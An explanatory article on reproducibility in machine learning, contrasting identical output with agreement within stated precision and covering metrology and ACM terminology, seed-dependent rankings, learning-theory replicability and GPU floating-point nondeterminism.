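# Reproducibility in machine learning: agreement within stated precision

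## What it means to reproduce a computational experiment

Reproducibility in machine learning is the extent to which people who repeat an experiment get the same result. In machine learning, a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples, and the result of an experiment is usually a score, such as the share of photographs the program labels correctly. The second score often differs a little from the first, even though anyone can copy the code and data that make up the experiment, which should make it easier to repeat than work in a chemistry laboratory. Someone then has to decide whether the difference matters.

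Suppose a team trains an image classifier that labels 91.2% of its test images correctly, then trains it again with the same code and data and gets 90.8%. Has the team reproduced its result?

A *run* is one complete execution of an experiment, from training to the final score, or from the first prompt to the final score if researchers only put questions to a finished language model. Training a neural network begins with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The program then changes these values step by step as it works through the training examples in shuffled order. Both the starting values and the shuffling come from a random-number generator, which computes its numbers by a fixed rule from one starting number, the *seed*. Runs with the same seed therefore get the same random choices from the generator. Their results may still differ, because modern software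 and hardware can introduce randomness of their own. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) treats this problem as more basic than poor documentation.

After training, the team scores the model on a *test set*, examples kept out of training. If the test set holds 1,000 images, scores of 91.2% and 90.8% mean 912 and 908 correct labels, a gap of four images.

Each run produces a *trained model*, one particular set of parameter values. The *method* is the training procedure that produced both trained models. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) draw the same distinction in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, where they call the method the "model" and the product of one run an "instance". They argue that science is mainly about the method, even if a user cares more about the instance. The team can claim that a particular trained model scores 91.2%, and anyone who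 loads the saved parameters and tests them on the same 1,000 images can expect the same count, or very nearly. It can't claim that the method scores 91.2%, because its second run gave a different score. The method has a spread of scores, and two runs give only a rough estimate of the average.

### Precision in measurement science

Laboratories faced this problem long before computer scientists did. In its standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, ISO (1994), the international standards body, notes that tests on presumably identical materials in presumably identical circumstances do not in general give identical results, because nobody can control every factor that influences the outcome. ISO therefore distinguishes *trueness*, how close the average of many results is to the accepted value, from *precision*, how close the results are to one another. For example, a bathroom scale that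 always reads two kilograms too high is precise but not true.

The standard dictionary of measurement terms is the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). It defines *measurement precision* as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects "under specified conditions". Precision is usually expressed as a standard deviation, the typical distance of a single result from the average. Repeatability is precision under a *repeatability condition*, in which the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place all stay the same and the measurements follow one another within a short time. Reproducibility is precision under a *reproducibility condition*, in which the places, operators and measuring systems differ. A specification of such a condition should list what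 changed and what did not, as far as is practical.

Both words therefore name an amount of scatter. Neither is a verdict of yes or no. There is even a formula that connects them, which Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes from a chemistry textbook:

$$s_R^2 = s_r^2 + s_L^2$$

Here $s_r$ is the standard deviation of results within one laboratory, $s_L$ is the standard deviation due to differences between laboratories, and $s_R$ is the reproducibility standard deviation, which includes both. If $s_r$ is 0.3 and $s_L$ is 0.4, then $s_R$ is 0.5, because the variances 0.09 and 0.16 add up to 0.25, whose square root is 0.5.

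*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) applies these definitions to machine learning unchanged. Its main example is a program that grades essays by language learners. The program's developers had published a score of 0.726 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four other teams tried to repeat the experiment exactly, and their first attempts gave 0.680, 0.680, 0.680 and 0.681. Many researchers in the field would consider a difference that large between two programs an impressive improvement. One of the four teams then ran the code inside a container, a packaged copy of a whole software environment, and got 0.722. Across all eight available scores, Belz calculated a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average, with a correction for the small sample) of about 3.8. This is the result's reproducibility in the VIM's sense, but it doesn't show that the four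 first attempts agree far more closely with one another than with the original.

### The ACM's definitions and the swap of 2020

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of computer science, awards badges to papers whose results others have checked. For that purpose it adopted three definitions in 2016, and Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traced them to the VIM, which the ACM cites as its source. The debt shows in the wording. Each definition begins with a "measurement" that someone can obtain "with stated precision", on multiple trials, and goes on to list who does the measuring and what stays the same:

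- *Repeatability*: the same team, with the same experimental setup.
- *Replicability*, as the ACM used the word in 2016: a different team with the same setup. For computational experiments, an independent group gets the same result with the authors' own artifacts, meaning their code, data and other files.
- *Reproducibility*, as the ACM used the word in 2016: a different team with a different setup. An independent group gets the same result with artifacts that it developed entirely by itself.

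Barba found that the definitions do not follow directly from their source, the VIM. The VIM does not define replicability, and its definition of reproducibility could equally cover someone outside the original team rerunning the original code, since the operator and the computer change but the object of study stays the same.

In the early 1990s the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout required his students to leave their theses in a state that let a colleague regenerate every figure with one command, and he called this reproducible research. Later writers in that tradition used "replication" for a new study with new data. By Barba's account, Chris Drummond was the first to swap the two words, in a 2009 paper for a machine-learning workshop in which he also questioned whether exact repetition is worth pursuing. The ACM's 2016 definitions matched Drummond's usage. Plesser thought this usage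 was correct because chemists and physicists had long used "reproducibility" for agreement between laboratories, while Barba judged Claerbout's usage to be predominant.

In 2020, the ACM's publications board swapped the meanings of "Results Replicated" and "Results Reproduced". The ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) reports that the National Information Standards Organization (NISO) had recommended bringing its terms into line with the wider scientific community. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey of the definitions, notes that computer science had been nearly alone in its earlier usage. A different team now *reproduces* a result if it uses the authors' own artifacts and *replicates* it if it uses independent ones. The ACM did not change the badges it had already awarded, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 certifies the same thing as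 a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021.

The ACM's definition of *replicability* now repeats, almost word for word, the VIM's conditions for reproducibility: different operators, systems and places. Swapping the two terms therefore did not bring the ACM's usage closer to the VIM's.

It also left the phrase "with stated precision" unchanged, and whether 91.2% and 90.8% agree depends on that phrase. The ACM sets no value for the precision and no procedure for stating one, and its explanation for computational experiments refers only to "the same result". Claerbout and a co-author wrote in 1992 that judging reproducibility no longer took an expert, since "a clerk can do it". That is true for checking that a regenerated figure matches the printed one. But a clerk comparing two accuracies 0.4 points apart needs a rule, and papers often don't report even the variation needed to set one. McDermott,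 Marinsek and colleagues annotated over 300 papers for *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) and found that only about 32% of the general machine learning papers and 17% of the computer vision papers described the variation around their results.

### Data, code and conclusions

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a National Academies study requested by the United States Congress, defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. The study's committee expected a repeated computation to match bit for bit in many cases. For some questions, it considered agreement within "an accepted range of variation" sufficient, and it named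 artificial intelligence and deep learning among the areas where researchers were still working out that range. It also warned that an exact match does not show that a computation is correct, because an undetected error in the code will produce the same wrong answer every time.

The National Academies committee separates reproduction from replication by whether the data are new, and the ACM by whether the artifacts are new, so they classify a common case differently. Machine-learning researchers often write their own version of a published method and test it on the same public dataset. The ACM calls this replication, but it does not quite fit either of the National Academies' definitions because the code is new and the data are not. Other cases do not fit neatly into the ACM's categories. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports reruns of original code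 on different machines and places them between reproduction and replication. According to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), studies of commercial language models fit neither definition, because the model may have changed since the original study and the published materials are often incomplete.

In 2016, Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis proposed resolving disputes over terminology by adding adjectives to "reproducibility". Bouthillier and colleagues adapted their three terms to computing. *Methods reproducibility* means that reusing the original code leads to the same results. *Results reproducibility* means that a reimplementation gives statistically similar values. *Inferential reproducibility* means that a different experimental setup leads to the same conclusion. The adaptation changed the meaning of methods reproducibility,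 which originally meant providing enough detail for others to repeat the procedure exactly, whether or not anyone did. The computing definitions are still in use, for instance in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The scheme is useful because a result can be reproducible at one level and not at another. Bouthillier and colleagues trained eight network designs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found that the ranking of the designs changed greatly from one random seed to the next. Anyone could have regenerated any of those rankings by fixing the seed, but the conclusion about which design is best would have failed with another seed.

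| Source | Same team, same conditions | Another team, the authors' code and data | Another team, its own code or new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCGM (the VIM) | repeatability | reproducibility | reproducibility, if the object measured is the same or similar |
| ACM, 2016 to 2020 | repeatability | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, since 2020 | repeatability | reproducibility | replicability |
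| National Academies | reproducibility | reproducibility | replicability, if the data are new |
| Goodman, as adapted by Bouthillier and colleagues | methods reproducibility | methods reproducibility | results reproducibility (new code) or inferential reproducibility (new setup) |

Machine learning researchers often use "reproducibility" more broadly than the ACM does. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers published since 2017 by their main concern. All were presented as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, but only 45.5% dealt with any of the three in the ACM's sense. The largest single group, 19.8%, dealt with deciding which of two or more models is better. Another 13.9% dealt with incentives for careful work, 12.9% with keeping a system working as its code and data age, 4% with the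 quality of data labels and 4% with using a method on new data. Definitions also vary across disciplines. In *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025) found no definition that all disciplines accept, and what counted as "agreement" ranged from an exact numerical match to the same conclusion.

In this report, a *repetition* is any further run of a specified experiment, whoever carries it out. *Reproduce* and *replicate* have the ACM's current meanings. A repetition gives *identical output* if its result matches the original to the last digit. It shows *agreement within stated precision* if its result falls inside a range published beforehand. The team with results of 91.2% and 90.8% did not get identical output, and nobody can judge whether the results agree within stated precision because the team never stated a range.

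### A score as a sum of three parts

Setting a sensible range requires some account of why scores differ. *ReproBridge* (2026), a proposal for packaging machine-learning research so that others can execute it faithfully, contains a compact one:

$$Y = \mu + D + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ is the measured score. $\mu$ (mu) is the true average score that faithful runs of the specified experiment would give if repeated indefinitely. $D$ is the *systematic shift*, the amount by which the average moves when the person running the experiment departs from its specification. $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is *random variation*, which differs from run to run and averages to zero.

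Suppose that $\mu$ is 91.0 and both of the team's runs were faithful, so $D$ is zero. Then $\varepsilon$ was +0.2 in one run and −0.2 in the other, and neither 91.2% nor 90.8% is the "real" score. A published score is also just one observation of $Y$, with its own random error.

A published score may also include a shift. *ReproBridge* follows the setup stated in the paper wherever the code conflicts with it. If a paper gives one learning rate (a *hyperparameter*, or setting that researchers choose before training; this one controls the size of each adjustment) and the authors' code contains another, the published score includes a $D$.

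Averaging over more runs affects the two kinds of error differently. For $n$ runs of the same procedure, the average score is

$$\bar{Y} = \mu + D + \bar{\varepsilon}$$

and $\bar{\varepsilon}$, the average of the random parts, shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, while $D$ stays where it was. Say a second team misreads the specification in a way that costs half a point, so that $D$ is −0.5, and say single runs scatter by 0.3. After one run the team might get 90.9 and notice nothing. After 100 independent runs its average will lie close to 90.5, typically within 0.03 of it, and the team will have a very steady estimate of the wrong quantity. The essay-grading program looks like such a case. Four teams landed within 0.001 of one another and about 0.046 below the original, and a change of software environment recovered most of the gap for the team that tried it.

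A gap between two single scores does not show which term produced it. *ReproBridge* separates the terms by collecting five human-verified reference results for each task. If those results are faithful and independent, their average estimates $\mu$ and their spread shows the size of $\varepsilon$. A mistake common to all five would distort the estimate of $\mu$ without being detected.

The model comes from the measurement sciences, as its authors acknowledge. NIST (1994), the American standards institute, reproduces the VIM's older definitions of random and systematic error. *Random error* is the difference between a result and the average of infinitely many measurements under the same conditions, and *systematic error* is the difference between that average and the value of the thing measured. The contents list of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*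 shows a basic model with the same structure: a general mean $m$, a laboratory's component of bias $B$ and an error term $e$.

Unlike the weight of a gold ring, $\mu$ depends on how the experiment is specified. If the specification includes the seed, and the software adds no other randomness, then $\varepsilon$ is zero and a faithful repetition gives identical output. A run with another seed then departs from the specification. If the specification covers the method but leaves the seed open, variation from changing the seed is part of $\varepsilon$, and a result of 90.8% after 91.2% may be ordinary variation.

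## Choosing between identical output and agreement within stated precision

Suppose the team that got 91.2% and then 90.8% fixes the seed, removes every other source of randomness and reruns its program. It now gets 91.2% every time, and so does anyone else who downloads the code and data. This shows that the published code and data produce the published number, but not that the code does what the paper describes or that the method would do as well with another seed. Testing either of those requires runs that differ in some way from the original, and a range within which the results should agree.

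### What identical output can show

Identical output is most useful while people are still working on the program. If repeated runs give identical scores, and a programmer's cleanup of the image-loading code moves the score from 91.2% to 91.1%, the cleanup has changed something it shouldn't have. If scores already varied by 0.3 points between runs, nobody would notice the change.

It also brings out steps that nobody wrote down. *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, 2007) describes how a researcher whose training run goes wrong lowers the learning rate or restarts with a new seed, then leaves this out of the paper because it doesn't seem to be part of the algorithm. A second team that follows the paper gets a different result. A script that regenerates the published number has to contain at least the settings that finally worked. Such gaps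 are common outside machine learning too. The National Academies committee heard from the *American Journal of Political Science*, which has a university rerun the computations in every article before publication. Only eight of the first 116 articles passed on the first attempt.

But a matching number is not evidence that the code is free of bugs, as the National Academies committee warned. In 2023, researchers published a text classifier built around the file-compression program gzip and reported that it beat BERT, a neural language model, on five datasets. The program labels a text by finding the *k* most similar labelled texts and taking the most common label among them. The researchers used *k* = 2, so the two neighbours often disagreed and produced a tie. Sinai (2023) explains that the released code calculated accuracy in a biased way in those cases, a problem that Ken Schutte had raised.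 One of the five datasets also had the same examples for training and testing. Anyone who only reran the code would have reproduced both faults along with the scores.

Reading the code, rather than running it, exposed the bias, and this was possible only because the researchers had released the code. The committee cites a similar case from economics, in which an attempt to reproduce earlier results uncovered errors in a widely used statistics program.

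### When to relax bitwise identity

The National Academies committee accepts a range instead of a bitwise match in some settings because, for example, parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Two runs on the same input data can then give slightly different answers, which are equally credible approximations of the correct value. Where a field needs more accuracy, the committee advises using higher-precision arithmetic or redesigning the algorithm.

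It allows researchers to accept a range only after they fully understand the numerical issues that affect the outcome. For the essay-grading program, a tolerance of 0.05, chosen because it sounded reasonable, would have passed all four of the low first attempts. Nobody would then have had a reason to try changing the software environment, which recovered most of the gap.

This kind of range covers numerical differences between repetitions of one computation. A claim about a method needs a wider range that also covers results from other seeds and sometimes from other people's code.

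### The dispute over exact repetition

Sonnenburg and colleagues argued that machine-learning researchers should publish their software, partly because publishing all the code behind their experiments could make results reproducible with little effort. They pointed to an exchange in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in which two researchers reported that they could not reproduce another group's results, and the group blamed the operating system. Sonnenburg and colleagues found this unsatisfactory. They argued that published code would expose undocumented tricks, such as functions tuned to one type of machine, and make errors and fraud easier to find.

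Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, treated their article as typical of a view he opposed. In his terms, which match the ACM's usage before 2020, reproducibility requires changes to the experiment and replicability avoids them. People who want to share the full code so that others can "reproduce exactly" are therefore asking for replicability.

Drummond then looked at how older sciences had used reproduction, taking as his example the discovery that light has a finite speed. By his account, the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed in 1671 that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and attributed this to the time light takes to travel between them. Many astronomers preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit and its interaction with its moons. In 1729 James Bradley convinced most of them by finding small changes in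 the apparent positions of stars that the Earth's motion alone could not explain but a finite speed of light could. In 1809 Jean-Baptiste Delambre used the eclipses of all Jupiter's known moons to calculate a speed very close to the modern one.

Timing Io again in the same way would not have settled anything, because the rival explanations fitted those observations too. Bradley's evidence came from stars and did not involve Jupiter. Drummond concluded that a second experiment is more powerful the more it differs from the first, because scientists ultimately accept the idea that the results support, rather than the results themselves. An exact repetition changes nothing, so it is the weakest test and can at most confirm that the experimenters did what they reported. Drummond thought fraud too rare in machine learning to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers, and called this form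 of repetition "one not worth having".

Drummond posted a short version on a website for open-source machine-learning software, where Sonnenburg replied that simply getting the same results again was very often hard. Another reader, Tom Fawcett, asked for a concrete example. Drummond chose semi-supervised learning, the idea that unlabelled examples can improve a classifier. He wrote that rerunning an early experiment would add no support for this idea, but trying many more algorithms and datasets would. He accepted that researchers had a problem with replication but doubted that it was worth much effort to fix.

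Gent (2013), in *The Recomputation Manifesto*, agreed that important results should survive a changed experiment but argued that exact repetition is also useful. His example was cold fusion, the claim in 1989 to have produced nuclear fusion at low temperature. Gent argued that if other scientists could replicate the original experiments exactly, they could find the technical flaw or else investigate whatever had produced the apparent effect. They can't do this with a changed experiment that fails, because the changes may have caused the failure. Gent also thought that repeatability matters most for experiments that are rarely repeated, since their flaws go unnoticed longest.

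Drummond (2017), in *Reproducible research*, conceded that cold fusion looked like a good case for the other side, but argued that many scientists had tried to reproduce it, failed, and moved on quickly, and that few results matter that much. He accepted open-source software and shared datasets but objected to making code and data a condition of publication, because reviewers would have to do narrow technical checks and would have less time to think about the research. He presented these arguments as an appeal to intuition and said that empirical support would be hard to generate. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* quotes Barba, who called Drummond's 2009 article "emphatic but essentially flawed".

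Drummond's ranking of the evidence seems right, and the semi-supervised example makes it hard to dispute. But his conclusion also depends on exact repetition usually working and so teaching little. Later evidence suggests otherwise. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) set out to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies and had to drop eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware. They fully or partly reproduced 86% of the articles that shared code and data, but 33% of those that shared only data. It hardly mattered if released code was poorly documented or incomplete, but poor documentation of the data did matter. The sample is small, and researchers who release code may be more careful in other ways. Still, a team that fails to reproduce a result without the code often can't tell whether the error is in the paper or in its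 own attempt.

Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, go further and call similar results from the same code and data a necessary step in verifying research. "Necessary" is too strong if Drummond's history is right, because Bradley confirmed Rømer's idea without repeating his observations. But checking for similar results takes little effort and makes a later disagreement much easier to explain.

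### How released code can get in the way

Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, start from Drummond's position. They hold that if a result can be regenerated with the authors' code but nobody can obtain it independently, the work is at best ineffective science. They then argue that releasing code can make that outcome more likely.

Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a widely used method from 2013 that represents each word as a list of numbers. Its authors released code along with the paper, and researchers who wanted to know why the method worked studied that code or direct translations of it. According to Raff and Farris, it took six years for anyone to publicly document that the code performs different steps from those in the paper, so nobody could have rebuilt the method from the paper alone. They argue that without the code, other people's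 failures would have forced the original authors to describe what they had really done, but because the code let everyone get the method to work, nobody had to understand it.

Their other example is Adam, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training. It is simple enough that many people have implemented it independently, but neither the paper nor the code explains where its default settings came from. Researchers later found that changing them could improve results considerably. In this case, the code neither helped nor did harm. Raff and Farris also warn that authors may be tempted to leave awkward details to the code, while reviewers may confirm that it runs without checking that it matches the text. They add that code is a poor substitute for a clear description because people find it harder to follow than prose.

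They say that open-source code is valuable and that withholding it is not usually better. They also admit that they don't know how to design a good experiment on the question. The word2vec case also supports releasing code, because somebody found the mismatch by comparing the paper with the code. We can only guess whether repeated failures to reproduce the result without code would have produced a correct description sooner. The 33% success rate that Gundersen and colleagues had without code suggests that many such failures would not have led to one.

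A paper's code and its description need separate tests, because rerunning the code doesn't test the description. To test the description, somebody has to write a new program from it, which Raff and colleagues call labour-intensive and highly understudied. The new program won't give identical output, so the person who writes it needs a stated range for judging whether the results agree.

### Repeatable runs and unstable rankings

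Even a correct program that matches its description can support a wrong conclusion if the conclusion depends on the seed. Bouthillier and colleagues tested this on image classification because it has a simple, undisputed score. They first showed that the ranking of eight network designs on MNIST changed greatly from seed to seed, then ran a larger main experiment.

They used ten network architectures, from the small LeNet to versions of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet with up to 201 layers. They trained each one ten times on each of six datasets, with a different seed each time. The seed fixed both the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples.

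They did all this twice, with two ways of setting the hyperparameters. In the "biased" version they used the values that ResNet's inventors had published for every architecture and dataset, which ought to favour ResNets. In the "unbiased" version they searched for good values separately for each architecture on each dataset, with the same search budget for all. Most published comparisons fall between these extremes, so a problem that appears in both probably affects ordinary practice. The two versions together included 1,200 final runs, and with the searches the study used as much computing as training over 7,000 networks in full.

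To see what a typical paper would have concluded, they picked one of the ten runs at random for each architecture on a dataset, ranked the architectures by those scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each repetition simulates a research group that trains each architecture once and publishes the ranking.

The order was unstable in both versions. On the easier datasets, the scores of different architectures overlapped so much that the winner of one draw often lost the next. The improved "pre-activation" ResNets should have stood out under the ResNet settings, but they did not. The larger VGG network consistently beat the smaller one, but the larger ResNets did not beat the smaller ones. A single run was therefore enough for some conclusions but not others, and a group that ran each architecture only once could not have known which. CIFAR100, a harder dataset, gave a fairly stable ranking in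 the opening illustration.

The published ranking histograms pool all six datasets, so part of their spread comes from differences between datasets. The separate error-rate histograms for each dataset show the effect of the seed more directly. The study also covers only image classification and kept the split between training and test data fixed, so it leaves out some of the variation that a full account of a method would include.

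Fixing the seed would make any of these runs repeatable, but it also changes the claim. For a faithful run, write the score with seed $s$ as

$$Y(s) = \mu + \varepsilon(s)$$

where $\mu$ is the method's average score over all seeds and $\varepsilon(s)$ is the luck of that particular seed. With $\mu$ at 91.0, as before, the team's first seed was worth +0.2. Every repetition with that seed gives 91.2%, and the average of a hundred repetitions is 91.2% too. Averaging normally shrinks random variation, but here the same error comes back each time. For anyone who wants to know $\mu$, fixing the seed has made random variation behave like a systematic shift.

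Comparisons have the same problem. If a group trains two methods once each, the gap between the scores is the gap between the two averages plus the difference in luck. Someone who reruns both programs with the original seeds will get the same winner, even if it won by luck. The group can claim only that one method beats the other with these seeds, and Bouthillier and colleagues point out that researchers who fix a seed can unintentionally limit their conclusions to it.

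They still see a use for identical output. They distinguish exploratory research, which looks for new ideas, from empirical research, which tests hypotheses, and they think shared code mostly speeds up exploratory research. Their example is batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. The original article had too little evidence for its explanation of why the technique works, and later work overturned that explanation, but the technique was a real improvement and many others built on it.

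### Identical output from fresh data

Theorists have found a way to ask for identical output and still learn something about the method. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, define a reproducible algorithm as one that gives the same output, with high probability, when two people run it on different samples from the same source and share their random choices. In symbols, an algorithm $A$ is $\rho$-reproducible if, for every source of data $D$,

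$$\Pr_{s_1, s_2, r}\left[A(s_1; r) = A(s_2; r)\right] \geq 1 - \rho$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two independent samples from $D$, and $r$ is the string of random bits that both people use, in effect a shared seed. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the two outputs differ with probability at most 5%. The authors later learned of the ACM's terminology and now call the property *replicability*.

This is far more demanding than a rerun because the data are new. The seed is shared, but the probability is taken over all seeds, so one lucky choice cannot satisfy the definition. The output also can't depend much on accidents of one sample, and such an algorithm provably performs about as well on new data as on its training data. The definition does not guarantee a good answer. A program that ignores its data and always returns the same classifier meets it, so theorists always require accuracy separately.

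Rounding to a randomly placed grid can make an algorithm's output identical on different samples. In the simplest case, two people estimate the same average from different samples and get 0.512 and 0.514. They have agreed beforehand to divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals of width 0.04, use the shared random bits to choose where the grid starts, and report the midpoint of the interval that contains their estimate. They report the same number unless a boundary falls between 0.512 and 0.514, which has a probability of 0.002/0.04, or one in twenty. Rounding reduces accuracy, since it can move each estimate by up to 0.02. The grid is placed at random because, if it were fixed in advance and the true average lay on a boundary, the two estimates would often land on opposite sides.

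The same calculation gives the amount of extra data needed. To keep the intervals narrow and disagreements rare, the gap between raw estimates must shrink to about $\rho$ times its original size. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the sample must grow by a factor of about $1/\rho^2$, or 400 for $\rho$ = 0.05. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better.

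Identical output requires even more data when the output is more complicated. Suppose a learner must choose one classifier from a list of $M$ candidates, one of which is always right. An ordinary learner needs data in proportion to $\log M$. Zhang (2026), in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, proved that a learner with identical output needs, in the worst case, data in proportion to $(\log M)^2/\rho^2$. For a million candidates, $\log M$ is about 14 and its square about 190. If the input distribution is known in advance, data in proportion to $(\log M)^{3/2}/\rho$ is enough.

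Identical output is impossible for some tasks, such as learning a cutoff on a line, like the temperature above which a machine fails. Samples can locate the cutoff closely but not exactly, and no single rounding scheme works for every possible distribution of temperatures. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2025) therefore studies weaker guarantees. In the approximate version, the classifiers from two runs may disagree on a small share $\gamma$ of the inputs, and the chance of a larger disagreement must be below $\rho$. Cutoffs then become learnable, with data in proportion to $1/\gamma^2 + 1/(\rho^2\alpha^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the extra error the learner may make and logarithmic factors are left out. Another version requires only that, for any one input fixed beforehand, both classifiers almost always give the same label.

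Approximate agreement needs much less data than identical output when the set of classifiers is rich, as measured by its VC dimension $d$. Ordinary learning needs data in proportion to $d/\alpha^2$, and approximate agreement multiplies this by about $1/\rho^2$ when $d$ is large. Identical output needs $d^2/(\rho^2\alpha^2)$ labelled examples, even if both people share a pool of unlabelled ones. Karbasi, Yang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning*, which studies programs that learn which action to take in each situation. With $N$ pairs of situation and action, their algorithms needed data in proportion to $N^3$ for identical decision rules, or $N^2$ if the running time could grow exponentially, and only $N$ for nearly equal rules.

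Near-agreement on an average takes almost no extra work. Hopkins and colleagues observe that if two estimates each lie within $\alpha$ of the true value, they lie within $2\alpha$ of each other. So if two teams each run a method often enough to know its average score to within 0.1 points, their results will agree to within 0.2, without sharing a seed or anything else beyond the specification. Getting both teams to produce the same trained network from different data would be harder, and ordinary training does not guarantee it.

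### Matching the standard to the claim

The right standard depends on what the claim specifies, because a repetition should keep that fixed and vary everything else. If nothing is left to vary, the outputs should be identical, except for differences within a numerical range that someone has justified. Otherwise, the people making the claim have to state the range within which results should agree.

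| Claim | Keep fixed | Vary | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| This code and data produce 91.2% | code, data, software, seed | nothing | identical output |
| This trained model scores 91.2% on this test set | saved parameters, test images | the computer | the same count of correct labels, or a justified numerical range |
| This method averages about 91% on this dataset | the specified method, the dataset | seed, and preferably the code | agreement within stated precision |
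| This method beats that one on this dataset | both methods, the dataset, an equal hyperparameter search | seeds | the same winner, judged on averages over many runs |
| This idea improves classifiers in general | the idea | algorithms, datasets, software | the same conclusion, whatever the scores |

Most papers make a claim from the lower half of the table but provide, at best, the materials for the top row. The team with the classifier should publish its code, its seed, and a range for its average. If another team's average falls outside that range, that team can rerun the original code with the original seed. If the rerun gives 91.2%, the team can look for a difference between the two implementations or a lucky seed behind the original number. If it gives a different number, the published files are incomplete or the software has changed, and the team should resolve that before it disputes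 the method.

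## Getting identical output from the same code

If the team with the image classifier wants 91.2% on every rerun, it has to control everything that affects the arithmetic, including software and hardware that nobody on the team wrote. The steps, in order, are:

1. Fix the code, data, libraries and hardware. The team notes the exact version of its code, the version number of every library and the model of its graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. For the data it stores a *hash*, a short string that a program computes from a file and that almost certainly changes if a single byte of the file does.
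2. Seed every random-number generator. A training script written in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, often draws on three: PyTorch's own, Python's, and the one in NumPy, a library for numerical work. The helper processes that load the data need seeds too.
3. Switch on deterministic operations, which always return the same result for the same input on the same software and hardware.
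4. Record the rest of the environment, such as the GPU driver and the launch options, and store the record with the results.
5. Train twice from the beginning, then compare hashes of the test predictions and of the final parameters.

Two trained models can each label 912 of 1,000 images correctly and be wrong about different ones, so matching final scores don't show that the models are identical. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) therefore compared hashes of the trained parameters from independent runs on the same hardware. Hashing the parameters is safer than hashing the saved file, which may also contain a name or a date.

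A container fixes the libraries, but it normally uses the host machine's driver and GPU. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of software that runs language models, gives a fuller record, listing the exact build of each program, the driver on each machine, the launch options and a checksum for each model. Partway through, the researchers had to move to a machine with a newer driver. Before collecting new results there, they reran two earlier sets of 80 tasks, and every word and reported probability matched.

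### Why seeding is not enough

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. They round after nearly every operation. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of an addition can change its result:

$$(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1 = 1 \qquad\qquad 10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 1) = 0$$

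If a computer adds 1 to −10²⁰ and then adds 10²⁰, it can get zero instead of 1. In the common 64-bit format, the numbers it can store near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so the 1 disappears in rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that shuffles eight numbers 10,000 times and adds them up each time. Their true sum is zero, but the program gets 102 different totals, all extremely small.

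A neural network computes many long sums, and a GPU splits each one among many cores. If every core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes (an *atomic addition*), the order depends on which core finishes first, which can change from run to run. Most GPU routines avoid this by combining the partial sums in a fixed order, usually with little loss of speed. The exceptions matter mainly in training, where the program works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Some common routines for this backward pass still use atomic additions.

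The computer may also use a different routine from one run to the next. PyTorch's guide *Reproducibility* (2026) gives the example of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations. The first time cuDNN is given an image of a particular size, it can time several ways of doing the calculation and keep the fastest. Small timing differences may lead it to pick another one in the next run, even on the same machine, and each adds numbers in its own order. Loading data with several processes can also change the order of the training examples, because the processes may finish in an unpredictable order.

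In 2020, Pham, Qian and colleagues, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, measured how much variation remains after seeding. They trained one image classifier 16 times on the same data, libraries and type of GPU, with every seed fixed but without forcing deterministic operations. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, a gap of 2.9 points. Without fixed seeds, the largest gap for the same network was 2.8 points, so seeding did not visibly reduce the spread. Seeding did help LeNet5, a much smaller network. Its gap was 90.4 points without fixed seeds, because four of the 16 runs barely learned anything, and at most 1.2 points with them.

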